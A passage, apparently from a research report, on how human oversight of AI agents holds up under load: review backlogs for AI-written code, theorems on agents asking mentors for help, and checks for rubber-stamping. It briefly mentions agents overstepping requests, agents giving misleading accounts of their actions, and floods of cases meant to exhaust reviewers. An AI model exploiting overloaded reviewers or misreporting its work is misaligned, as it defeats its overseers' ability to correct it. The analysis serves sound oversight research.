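Part of the difference must come from what they are judging. There is much more to object to in a plan, since a user may reject even a harmless one because she prefers a different approach or has just remembered a requirement. A command that carries out an approved plan has, in a sense, already been approved, so it would be surprising if she rejected 39 percent of those.

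Users also review plans and commands in different circumstances. They see a plan before the work starts, when changing course is easy. Plans are far less frequent than command prompts, and they describe in ordinary language what the agent is trying to achieve. Command prompts interrupt the work, perhaps dozens of times a day, and each shows a line of code whose effects the user may not know.

Plans also let users see when an agent is going beyond their request, which is harder to see from individual command prompts. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of agents that did more than they had asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed. Each step was permitted, so a user who checked the steps one at a time would have had no obvious point at which to stop the agent.

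The rejection rate shows that people still turn down some plans, which gives some support to the idea that companies should let a model approve commands and have people review plans. But it doesn't show that people catch bad plans. To test that, someone would have to plant a plan with a serious flaw, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and count how many users noticed.

### Who reads the code afterwards

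Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without any check because people can review the edits later. Most companies do this through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reads before it becomes part of the shared code. The queue of pull requests waiting for review has been growing too.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of them. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

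| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

By these figures, 11 of every 100 pull requests at the start had no human review and 39 had a written comment. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 by the end, of which about 99 had no human review and 65 had a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the additional pull requests got a quick approval or went to the software.

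The company saw no obvious damage. The share of changes it later had to undo stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures would miss a security hole nobody has found yet, or code that becomes harder to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught, or much of the earlier human review may have caught little.

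Reviewers could be approving more because they have too much to read or because they have got used to the agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) make a case for habit. They followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

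Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Reviewers mostly comment when something needs fixing, so better code would also reduce comments. The company data fit overload better than habit. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely to get a human review as the others, and they got slightly more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also found that comments per line fell for both kinds of change.

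Evidence from public projects is less consistent. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61 percent got no review at all. Of the rest, AI systems alone reviewed 59 percent and people alone 10 percent. Many small projects never review anything, so these figures alone don't show that human oversight has collapsed. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's. The reviewers' comments differed more clearly, with about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work being instructions to an AI system, compared with under 2 percent on people's work.

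Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. If the developer who started the agent also approves its work, one researcher may count that as human review and another as self-review. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone could reverse the comparison between agents and people.

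Reviewers report being stretched. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and interviewed 24. About 41 percent said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 percent said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9 percent of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

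Most of these reviewers already used AI, and 78 percent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But those who used it found keeping up no easier, and if anything slightly harder. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to adopt the tools. The tools also produce comments that someone has to read. OpenAI reports that its AI reviewer comments on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and that 46 percent of those comments lead the author to change the code. That rate is far higher than for hospital alerts, but more than half of the comments still lead to no change.

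Some projects shift review work to whoever submits the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that most did not object to AI-written changes in themselves, but wanted each change to be limited and to come with an explanation, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for it afterwards. The paper also cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies at 118 of 1,000 popular projects. Of those 118, 74 percent required human involvement. Such rules make each submission take more work, so there should be fewer of them. But an agent can also write the explanation and the tests, and then a reviewer has to find out whether the submitter has read any of it.

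## Do value questions become rarer as answers accumulate?

Software projects that publish rules on AI-written code hope to settle a question once instead of in every review. People who expect an overload of referrals to pass similarly hope that each answer will spare reviewers a whole class of later questions. Since 2020, researchers have proved several theorems about agents that ask for help on a shrinking share of their decisions. The proofs require conditions that are harder to meet for value questions than for questions of fact.

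### A falling rate and a growing total

In these theorems, an agent makes T decisions. For each one, it can act alone or ask a mentor (a person or trusted program) to show what the mentor would do. Let Q(T) be the expected number of questions the agent asks over those T decisions. Q(T) is sublinear if Q(T) / T approaches zero as T grows. The share of decisions the agent asks about then shrinks toward zero, but the agent may never stop asking.

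If Q(T) = √T, the agent would ask 1,000 questions in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first hundred million. The rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, while the total would grow tenfold. This law is an illustration, and none of the theorems below proves it.

Reviewers' workload depends on the number of questions per day. Under the square-root law, an agent that makes a steady million decisions a day asks 1,000 questions on the first day, 414 on the second and about 50 on the hundredth. If the volume of decisions doubles every year instead, the yearly number of questions grows by about 41 percent a year, so the reviewers' workload keeps rising.

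Value questions may also take longer than five minutes each. The 20 reviewers in the earlier example have 120 hours a day in total, so if each question takes two hours, they can answer 60 a day. Under the square-root law, the number of new questions falls to 60 a day on day 70, when about 4,200 are waiting, and the team clears the backlog around day 278. This estimate is optimistic, because the agent can't apply an answer to similar cases while the question is still in the queue. The theorems all assume that the mentor answers at once.

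### When similar cases have similar answers

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can't learn by trial and error because some mistakes are irreparable. Each decision carries some chance of such a catastrophe, and the overall chance of getting through all T decisions safely is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each one. The agent's regret is the overall chance for the mentor it can ask for help, minus its own.

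The paper's first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a sublinear number of questions has regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides a line of possible cases into sections, and the right answer in one section gives no information about the others. If the agent faces a million decisions spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about 450,000 times. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which makes the chance of surviving all of them about 1 in 77,000.

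The positive theorem therefore requires some order in the mentor's answers. One assumption, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, limits the cost of borrowing an answer from a similar case:

| payoff of the mentor's answer for this case − payoff here of its answer for another case | ≤ L × distance between the two cases

L is a fixed number. The mentor must also follow one fixed policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every case. This policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. "Approve every payment below some amount" belongs to such a class. A class in which every section of the line can have its own answer is too complex to learn this way.

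The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor at random times to see which policies predict the mentor's choices. It also asks whenever a case is too far from every answered case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the questions about unfamiliar cases limit how bad each mistake can be, since the agent acts alone only near a case in which the mentor chose the same action. With the right distance limit, total regret approaches zero as runs get longer.

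Unfamiliar cases become rarer because each answer also covers similar cases. If one number between 0 and 1 describes each case and the agent asks when the nearest answered case is more than 0.1 away, about ten answers per action cover every case. With two numbers, it takes on the order of 100 answers per action, and with ten numbers, on the order of 10 billion.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also do a task well in a world where their actions have permanent effects. Their limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions it takes to describe a case. They call this "only barely sublinear" when n is large. With all constants set to one, the laws compare like this:

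| Growth law | Questions in 1 million decisions | Questions in 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (illustration) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 1 | 32,000 | 1 million |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 10 | 534,000 | 43 million |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 100 | 934,000 | 91 million |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask far fewer questions if real cases cluster in a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also expect past examples to help, because their agent starts with no knowledge. But a dispute over an estate could easily need ten dimensions, such as the son's income, his sister's needs, and what their mother promised each of them.

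### Agents that distrust whatever is new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that doesn't need a measure of distance. The agent holds many models of how the world might work and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. It considers the most probable models, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

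Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on the fact that, for any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches the true world up to that event and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No past observation is evidence against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still considers it. A plan that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers, without needing to be told which events are bad.

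They also prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, but not how fast. It could fall as slowly as 1 / ln(t), where t counts the decisions so far. At that rate, the agent would ask roughly 79,000 questions in its first million decisions and 5.8 million in its first hundred million.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a limit on how fast questions accumulate for an agent that only tries to copy its mentor. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the mentor assigns to it, and asks the mentor with whatever probability is left over. These lowest probabilities add up to nearly 1 when the models agree, so the agent rarely asks unless they disagree. It may never stop asking entirely, but the paper's theorem implies that the number of questions over T steps grows no faster than T to the power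 two-thirds.

In a toy test, the agent learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the travel agent it was copying. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about three steps out of eight, so its questions covered roughly 4 percent of the real requests. The theorem's limit for these settings is far above 32,768, so the agent did much better than the proof guarantees. But the clients' tastes never changed, and the travel agent always knew them.

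The latest of these agents, described in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), treats rewards as low as −L as possible, although the real ones always lie between 0 and 1. Once it has been receiving high rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does.

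The random handovers make up most of the mentor's work in the long run. The probability that one starts at decision t is t to the power −1/3, which is 1 percent at the millionth decision. Each handover also has to last long enough to show where the mentor's approach leads. If the agent values each step at 99 percent of the one before, the formula gives a length of about 230 steps at the millionth decision. The mentor would then be in control about 70 percent of the time, and about 40 percent at the hundred-millionth decision. Under the theorem, this share eventually goes to zero, but too slowly to help with a staffing plan.

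By contrast, the number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. This is the closest any of the theorems comes to showing that questions run out. The limit is proportional to L, and L has to double for each additional bit in the shortest program that recognises the catastrophe. The limit is therefore much higher for catastrophes that take longer to describe.

The reason for the limit matters even more for value questions. Ebtekar and Cohen count a moment as novel if a short program could pick it out from everything that came before. There are only so many short programs, so only a limited number of moments can count as novel. A moral situation that takes a longer description may not trigger a handover. The agent could therefore stop asking while new moral situations keep arriving.

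### Borrowed answers and unreliable mentors

Suppose a reviewer rules that a son may stay in his late mother's house. In the next estate everything is the same, except that the mother had promised the house to her daughter. The cases are close by almost any measure, but the answer might be the opposite. Plaut and colleagues consider a similar problem with X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity should place spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres far apart. Doctors can learn from patients' later health whether the risk jumps there, but whether a promise should outweigh a son's need for a home is a value question. Somebody has to answer it before the agent can measure how similar the two estates are. The algorithm also needs to measure these distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar cases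 is a major open problem.

Most of these theorems compare the agent with the mentor's actual behaviour, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. An agent can easily match a mentor who is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Where nobody reliable is available, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for the task. The safety result for the Golden Handcuffs agent also assumes that the mentors never cause the bad event themselves, even when they take over partway through something another policy began. That assumption fails for a mentor who has spent hours approving requests without checking them.

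A panel whose members disagree poses a different problem. Plaut's agents need one fixed policy to learn. The imitator can learn from a mentor whose choices vary, but it copies the variation. If 60 percent of rulings let the son stay and 40 percent make him leave, the imitator will eventually stop asking and evict about four sons in ten, more or less at random, even though no one has settled the disagreement.

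Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that a mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and study an agent that can instead abstain for a guaranteed reward of zero. If every new case is far from all earlier ones, the agent can't safely learn when acting is worthwhile, and its regret can't be sublinear. Abstaining isn't always neutral. If the agent leaves the estate alone, the son keeps the house and his sister gets nothing from it.

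People can also change the cases in response to the answers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) examines games between a human and a machine assistant, which are part of the origin of referral schemes. It proves that if the environment adapts to what the players do, and the human has fewer possible actions than there are possible preferences, no algorithm can learn to play some of these games well. With two human actions, such as yes and no, the average regret in such a game stays at or above one-sixth per round. The paper's useful guarantees depend on assuming that the environment doesn't react to the players. That assumption is hard to accept for a system with opponents, such as money launderers who split their deposits to stay under a reporting limit, but more reasonable for one that sorts a family's photographs.

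### New situations faster than people can think

AI itself can also change the world. Wei Dai notes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that a machine learning system trained on one range of cases may fail on others, and sees no reason to think that human values are free of this weakness. Even an AI trying to do what people want could give them new powers or unfamiliar choices faster than their moral thinking can adapt.

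If that is right, adding reviewers would ease the shortage but would also produce more unreliable answers. The mentor in the theorems has an answer ready for every case, but a person who faces a situation unlike anything she has thought about may give an answer that depends on her mood or on how the agent worded the question. The agent would then apply that answer to thousands of similar cases.

One possible reply is that people have safeguards that work faster than moral reflection. Someone whose theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people may still recoil from doing it, and the instinct is then a better guide than the theory. This reply is convincing for atrocities, but it helps less with questions such as whether a company may keep running a simulation of a dead employee, where people's instincts may conflict or be missing. AI could also help people think such questions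 through, but the more it shapes their answer, the less that answer works as an independent check on the AI.

Even a small share of novel questions can make the optimistic forecast wrong. Suppose 1 in 10,000 decisions raises a new kind of value question that no earlier answer covers. At a million decisions a day, that is 100 new questions a day for as long as the system runs. From about day 25, they outnumber the questions that the square-root law produces, and the team that can answer 60 a day never catches up. If the share is 1 in 100,000, the team gets ten such questions a day and keeps up easily once the early surge has passed. Whether the optimistic or the pessimistic forecast is right depends on this share, which nobody has measured.

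Answers can also go out of date. If an organisation relies on 10,000 past rulings, reconsidering each one every year takes about 27 rulings a day, on top of any new questions.

### Precedent makes repeat questions cheaper

Courts have relied on precedent for centuries, and they still receive repeat cases. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the states that signed its founding treaty. Protocol 14, an amendment to that treaty that took effect in 2010, cited the court's continually increasing workload as a reason for change. It allowed a single judge to reject a clearly inadmissible application, with no appeal. It also allowed three judges instead of seven to decide the merits of a case if the court's case law already settled the underlying question.

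Suppose 70 people bring the same complaint, and the law on it is already settled. If each judge reads each file once, committees of three need 210 readings, while panels of seven would need 490. The committees still do far more work than answering the question once would take, because the other 69 people also want a remedy and a judge has to check that their cases are the same. If a state loses one case but does not change the underlying law, more of these complaints will follow.

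Meta's Oversight Board hasn't clearly reduced the flow of questions either. It received nearly as many appeals in the last quarter of 2022 as in the second quarter of 2021, although it had issued dozens of rulings and recommendations by then. These totals don't separate repeat questions from new ones, and they depend on how many posts Meta removes and how many users know about the Board. To show that rulings reduce repeat questions, the Board would have to compare the number of appeals on a point before and after ruling on it.

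A referral scheme could save more human review than a court does, because the software can apply a past ruling without sending the case to anyone. But the outcome then depends entirely on the software's judgement that the two cases are alike. A person who loses in court can argue that her case is different, whereas the son in the estate example may never learn that the agent decided his case by comparing it with someone else's.

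### How often coding agents stop to ask

Coding agents provide some data on what happens to questions as people gain experience with a system. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much autonomy people give its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. For experienced users, the share was over 40 percent, according to the study's summary in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

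Users caused this decline by turning the questions off. The agent didn't learn their preferences from their answers, which is how the optimists expect questions to become rarer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that part of the shift may reflect people changing the default settings to suit them. Anthropic's later switch to auto mode shows how much the settings matter. By Anthropic's account, developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day under the old prompts. The new default removed most of those prompts without anyone having answered them.

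Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new ones did. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, so their supervision didn't simply shrink.

The agent's own requests for clarification are closer to the questions in a referral scheme. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a software vendor's summary of the study, reports that the agent made 35 percent of these stops to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather diagnostic information and 13 percent to clarify a vague request. A choice between approaches can depend on the user's preferences, so some of these stops probably raised small value questions. The summary also reports that the agent asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as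 on simple ones.

If that pattern holds, questions could become rarer for each kind of task while the total stays level, because people give a capable agent harder work. The Decoder lists more ambitious tasks among the likely reasons agents now work for longer without a break. The published figures can't separate the two effects because they don't follow the same users and kinds of task over time.

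People also don't always want to give the general answers that would make later questions unnecessary. Most of the standing rules they set in Yan's experiment required the agent to ask each time. They may have been wise to wait until they knew the details, but each of those rules guaranteed another question.

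## What the record predicts for AI systems that refer value questions to people

None of the hospitals, banks or software companies described so far ran a referral scheme for value questions, so any prediction about one is an extrapolation from a different kind of case. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest, but it chooses which cases to take.

### How a value question differs from an alert

Because no later fact settles a value question, an organisation can't calculate precision, count missed cases or rank its reviewers by accuracy. It can measure how often reviewers agree, but a whole panel may agree because its members share the same prejudice.

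Careful people with the same facts can also reach opposite answers to a value question. If two bank analysts disagree about whether a payment is criminal, one of them is wrong and a manager may be able to find out which, but two panel members who disagree about whether the son may stay in his late mother's house may both have done their job properly. This makes a careless reviewer of value questions hard to spot, because almost any answer she gives could also have come from a careful one.

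Deliberation is slow. An analyst can compare a payment with the customer's history in five minutes, but a panel may want to hear from the son and his sister, look for similar rulings and argue about them. The Oversight Board's early cases took 74 days on average to decide and implement.

A ruling on a value question can also govern many later cases. An analyst who wrongly clears a payment makes an error in one case, but if a panel wrongly puts price ahead of a family's home, the error affects every estate to which the agent applies the ruling. Reuse makes long deliberation more practical. If 50 hours of work settle 10,000 estates, the work averages 18 seconds per estate.

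Finally, the AI system writes the question that people review. A doctor who gets a drug alert can look up the two drugs it names. In a referral scheme, the agent selects the facts, describes the conflict and will often recommend an answer. It could ask the panel "May I accept the highest offer, as the will allows?" or "May I sell the house while the son is living in it?" Both questions could describe the case accurately, but they would probably get different answers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with a system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own view, and evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of what drove their actions. Courts reduce this problem by letting each side put its own case, which takes more time.

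### A hundred questions a day and a panel of 50

Suppose a company's AI system makes ten million decisions a day, and one in 100,000 raises a value question that no earlier ruling covers. That gives 100 new questions a day. If five people spend ten hours each on each question, a day's questions take 5,000 hours. If each person can do six hours of concentrated work a day, the company needs about 830 people.

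A large company could afford that many, since Facebook had 15,000 moderators in 2023. But 830 people would have to sit as about 166 separate panels. They would issue some 25,000 rulings a year, and someone would have to notice when two of them conflicted. A company that wants a few respected people to decide its value questions is more likely to appoint, say, 50. They have 300 hours a day between them, which is enough for six questions. Something then has to give:

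| What the company changes | Result with a panel of 50 |
|---|---|
| Time per question | Five people spend 36 minutes each on a question instead of ten hours |
| What counts as a value question | The system refers six cases a day, or one decision in about 1.7 million |
| How long questions wait | After 250 working days, 23,500 questions are waiting, and a new one would wait almost 16 years |
| Number of decisions | The system makes 600,000 decisions a day instead of ten million |

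Cutting the number of decisions would reduce the company's volume by 94 percent, so it will probably choose one of the other three options or end up with one by default. How each would turn out is harder to say. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee it in real settings is only beginning.

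### Approvals without judgement

With 36 minutes each, panel members would still read the question but have little time to look for facts the agent left out. If they rubber-stamped the agent's recommendation, it would most likely be because it seemed reasonable. Under more pressure, some would stop reading, much as Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

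Suppose panel members would accept 70 percent of the agent's recommendations if they read every question carefully, but they read only one in ten and approve the rest. Of every 100 rulings, 97 are approvals, and panel members read the question for only seven of those. All 97 look the same in the log, and the company can cite them as human endorsements when a customer complains.

The approvals do more harm if the company trains its system on them, the feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues warn about. The system would learn from a 97 percent approval rate in a class of cases where careful people would reject 30 percent of its recommendations. It might also treat the whole class as settled and stop referring it to people, making a ruling nobody had thought about a lasting precedent.

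A bank that trained its software on careless approvals would eventually hear from customers who had lost money, but careless rulings on value questions have no such correction. Mitchell and colleagues would use approvals in training only if somebody audits them against independent measures of oversight quality, which are hard to find for value questions. User satisfaction is not an adequate measure, because in a study they cite, some people's beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality over conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, yet those people rated the conversations favourably.

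Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the problem, so they missed defects that produced no visible error and were still confident. A panel member who checks only that a question is clear and the recommendation polite could feel just as sure about a flawed recommendation.

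There is good evidence that overloaded reviewers approve too readily, but most of it concerns short, repetitive prompts. People may think harder about larger questions, and Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans they see. The effect on training is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues infer it from how developers train and evaluate models, and call it a "potential" feedback loop. The effect also depends on developers continuing to train on people's approvals. If they rely more on feedback from other AI systems, reviewers' decisions will influence training less, which will reduce both the damage from careless approvals and the correction from careful rejections.

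### A definition that shrinks

A bank's threshold is a number that someone has to change. A referral scheme is more likely to use criteria such as "novel" or "value-laden", which a company can narrow without appearing to change anything. The company might specify that a family dispute counts only if somebody has threatened to sue. It might also reward the system for finishing tasks without interruption, or let it apply old rulings to less and less similar cases.

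Someone also has to decide which cases fit the definition, which raises a dilemma described in *Flow-by-Flow*. If an AI system decides, it can make the same kinds of error that review is supposed to catch, but if people decide, they use up the capacity that the filter was meant to save. With ten million decisions a day, the AI system will have to make nearly all of these judgements.

U.S. Bank could sample cases from below its thresholds and count the reports it had missed because of its caps. Nobody could make such a count for a system that refers value questions to people. Reviewers could read a sample of the cases the system had decided alone and say which ones they would have wanted to see. But the company could answer, perhaps correctly, that other reasonable people would have left those cases to the system.

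The company could also explain any fall in referrals innocently, by saying that the system has learned from earlier rulings. According to the theorems on asking for help, a well-designed agent should ask about a shrinking share of its decisions. A chart of referrals per month would look the same whether the system had learned what people want or the company had told it to stop asking.

Some short-staffed companies will likely narrow the definition of a value question. This is cheaper than hiring and easy to defend, and several banks did something similar even though examiners could inspect their records. The bank cases can't be used to estimate how many companies would do it, because they come from enforcement actions, which don't include banks that staffed their monitoring properly.

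### While a question waits

If the company keeps both the definition and the full ten hours per person, the questions pile up. Meanwhile the system has to do something about the son and the house, and whatever it does in effect answers the question before the panel reaches it. It sells the house if its instructions and training incline it to get the best price. If its designers told it to hold off when in doubt, the son stays and his sister gets nothing.

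Similar cases will arrive while the first one awaits a ruling. If estates with a child living in the house come up 50 times a day and a ruling takes 74 days, the system handles 3,700 of them before the panel rules. If the panel disagrees with what the system did, it would have to reopen them, many with new owners in the house, or apply its ruling only to later estates. The panel might well hesitate to rule against the system for that reason.

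Courts may not settle these questions any sooner. Blycha and colleagues write that answers to legal questions about an agent's conduct, when they come at all, come slowly and after the event. Delay can also be deliberate. Turan mentions research on attacks that flood or tire human reviewers. Anyone who prefers the system's default behavior could submit a stream of awkward cases to keep the panel from reaching the important one.

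This is the safest of the three predictions, because it follows from arithmetic once more questions arrive than the panel can settle. The harm is much less certain. If the panel would have agreed with the system on 90 of the 94 questions it doesn't reach each day, the system's answer is wrong by the panel's standards on four questions a day. If it would have agreed on half of them, the number is 47. Nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth without having the panel rule on a random sample of the waiting questions.

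### Why the panel might keep up

New value questions may be much rarer than one decision in 100,000. The panel of 50 can keep up if one decision in 1.7 million raises a new value question, and nine people could do the work if one in ten million does. A company would have to measure how often its own system raises these questions, because accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unassisted accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

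The panel could also review similar questions together. If the day's 100 questions fall into five groups of 20, and each group takes 60 hours instead of the 50 hours that one question takes alone, the work fills the 300 hours available. But if the agent does the grouping and puts every dispute over a house under "sales", the panel may never notice that one of them involves a promise.

A policy ruling also prevents later questions. For example, the panel might rule that an agent may never sell an occupied home without the occupant's written consent. Six rulings a day would be enough if each settled an average of about 17 questions. However, a policy that broad will be wrong for some of them, such as the estate where the occupant moved in the week after the funeral. Reid and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for companies that can't assess in advance everything a general-purpose agent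 might do. The agent would submit its plans for a case to people for approval before starting.

Many value questions can also wait. A family can usually put off selling a house for a few months, and the agent could pay the bills and keep up the insurance in the meantime. Waiting lets the panel catch up after a burst of questions, such as one that follows a product launch, but if 100 questions arrive every day and the panel settles six, the backlog keeps growing.

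*Flow-by-Flow* predicts that review becomes nominal when reviewers or the organisation using the AI are accountable for the errors that people detect, review capacity is limited and grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can easily produce more material. A panel of 50 clearly meets the condition on capacity. But a company that runs its own AI system has no open population of submitters and can slow the system down whenever it likes. The prediction is therefore weaker for such a company than for one that lets millions of customers launch agents.

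### Checks that work without a right answer

An organisation can plant questions with a flaw that doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, the agent's summary might omit a mother's promise to her daughter that the attached papers mention. A panel that never asks about the promise hasn't read the papers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing such an error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining. Planted questions can show whether a panel read the material, but not whether it reasoned well about it.

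An organisation could test whether haste changes reviewers' answers by adapting a method that Reid and colleagues propose for ordinary oversight, which is to take past cases, establish the right answer with enough time and resources, and compare it with what reviewers caught under their normal load. On a value question, the unhurried answer is still an opinion, so the organisation needs two unhurried panels to measure how often people disagree even when they have time. If the panels agree with each other on 80 percent of questions, but hurried reviewers agree with either panel on only 60 percent, haste is probably changing about a fifth of the answers. If both figures are 60 percent, the disagreement is about values and more time won't remove it.

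Testing one question with two unhurried panels takes 100 person-hours. If the panel of 50 spent a tenth of its time on such tests, it would have 30 person-hours a day for them and could test about 75 questions a year. That is enough to detect a 20-point gap but probably not a five-point gap.

Time per ruling is easy to record. If five people were supposed to spend ten hours each on a question and they approved it in two minutes, they didn't deliberate. A long review time is much weaker evidence that they did, because people can leave a file open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues recommend watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. They would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, which is harder to fake than time. They warn that all this monitoring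 is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people change their behavior to score well on a measure once they know about it.

Sampling the cases that the system didn't refer could expose a narrowed definition, but a random sample is impractical. If the system refers six of each day's 100 value questions, the other 94 are spread among ten million decisions. Reviewers would have to read about 106,000 decisions to find one of them, which would take the whole panel six days at a minute per decision.

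Another test takes less work. Each time the company changes its system, it can rerun the questions that an earlier version referred to people and nobody answered. If the new version decides them itself, and no ruling on a similar question covers them, the definition has narrowed. The test requires the company to keep unanswered questions instead of closing them automatically after 48 hours, as Meta did with some users' reports.

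Publishing the number of unreviewed questions would show the backlog, as the Oversight Board's figures do for appeals. A useful report would give the number of questions referred, decided and still open, along with what the system did in the open cases. But a company could shrink the backlog by narrowing its definition of a value question, so it would also have to publish that definition and every change to it.

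The strictest check is a rule that restricts what the system may do when reviewers are overloaded. Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Once the load exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. If estates and medical care produce 94 of the 100 daily questions but only 2 percent of all decisions, the company could withdraw from those two fields and keep the other 98 percent of its decisions. Some people would lose a service they valued, and those who depend on it during an emergency could be harmed if it stopped suddenly.

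A rule like this deals with waiting and with hurried rulings, but it gives managers even more reason to define value questions narrowly, because each one counts towards a limit that could close part of the business. The rule therefore works only if somebody other than those managers controls the definition. That could be a regulator or the panel itself, although working on the definition would leave the panel less time for questions.

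### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Human oversight will soon be a legal duty in the European Union for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable the people in charge to:

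- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies someone remotely from features such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

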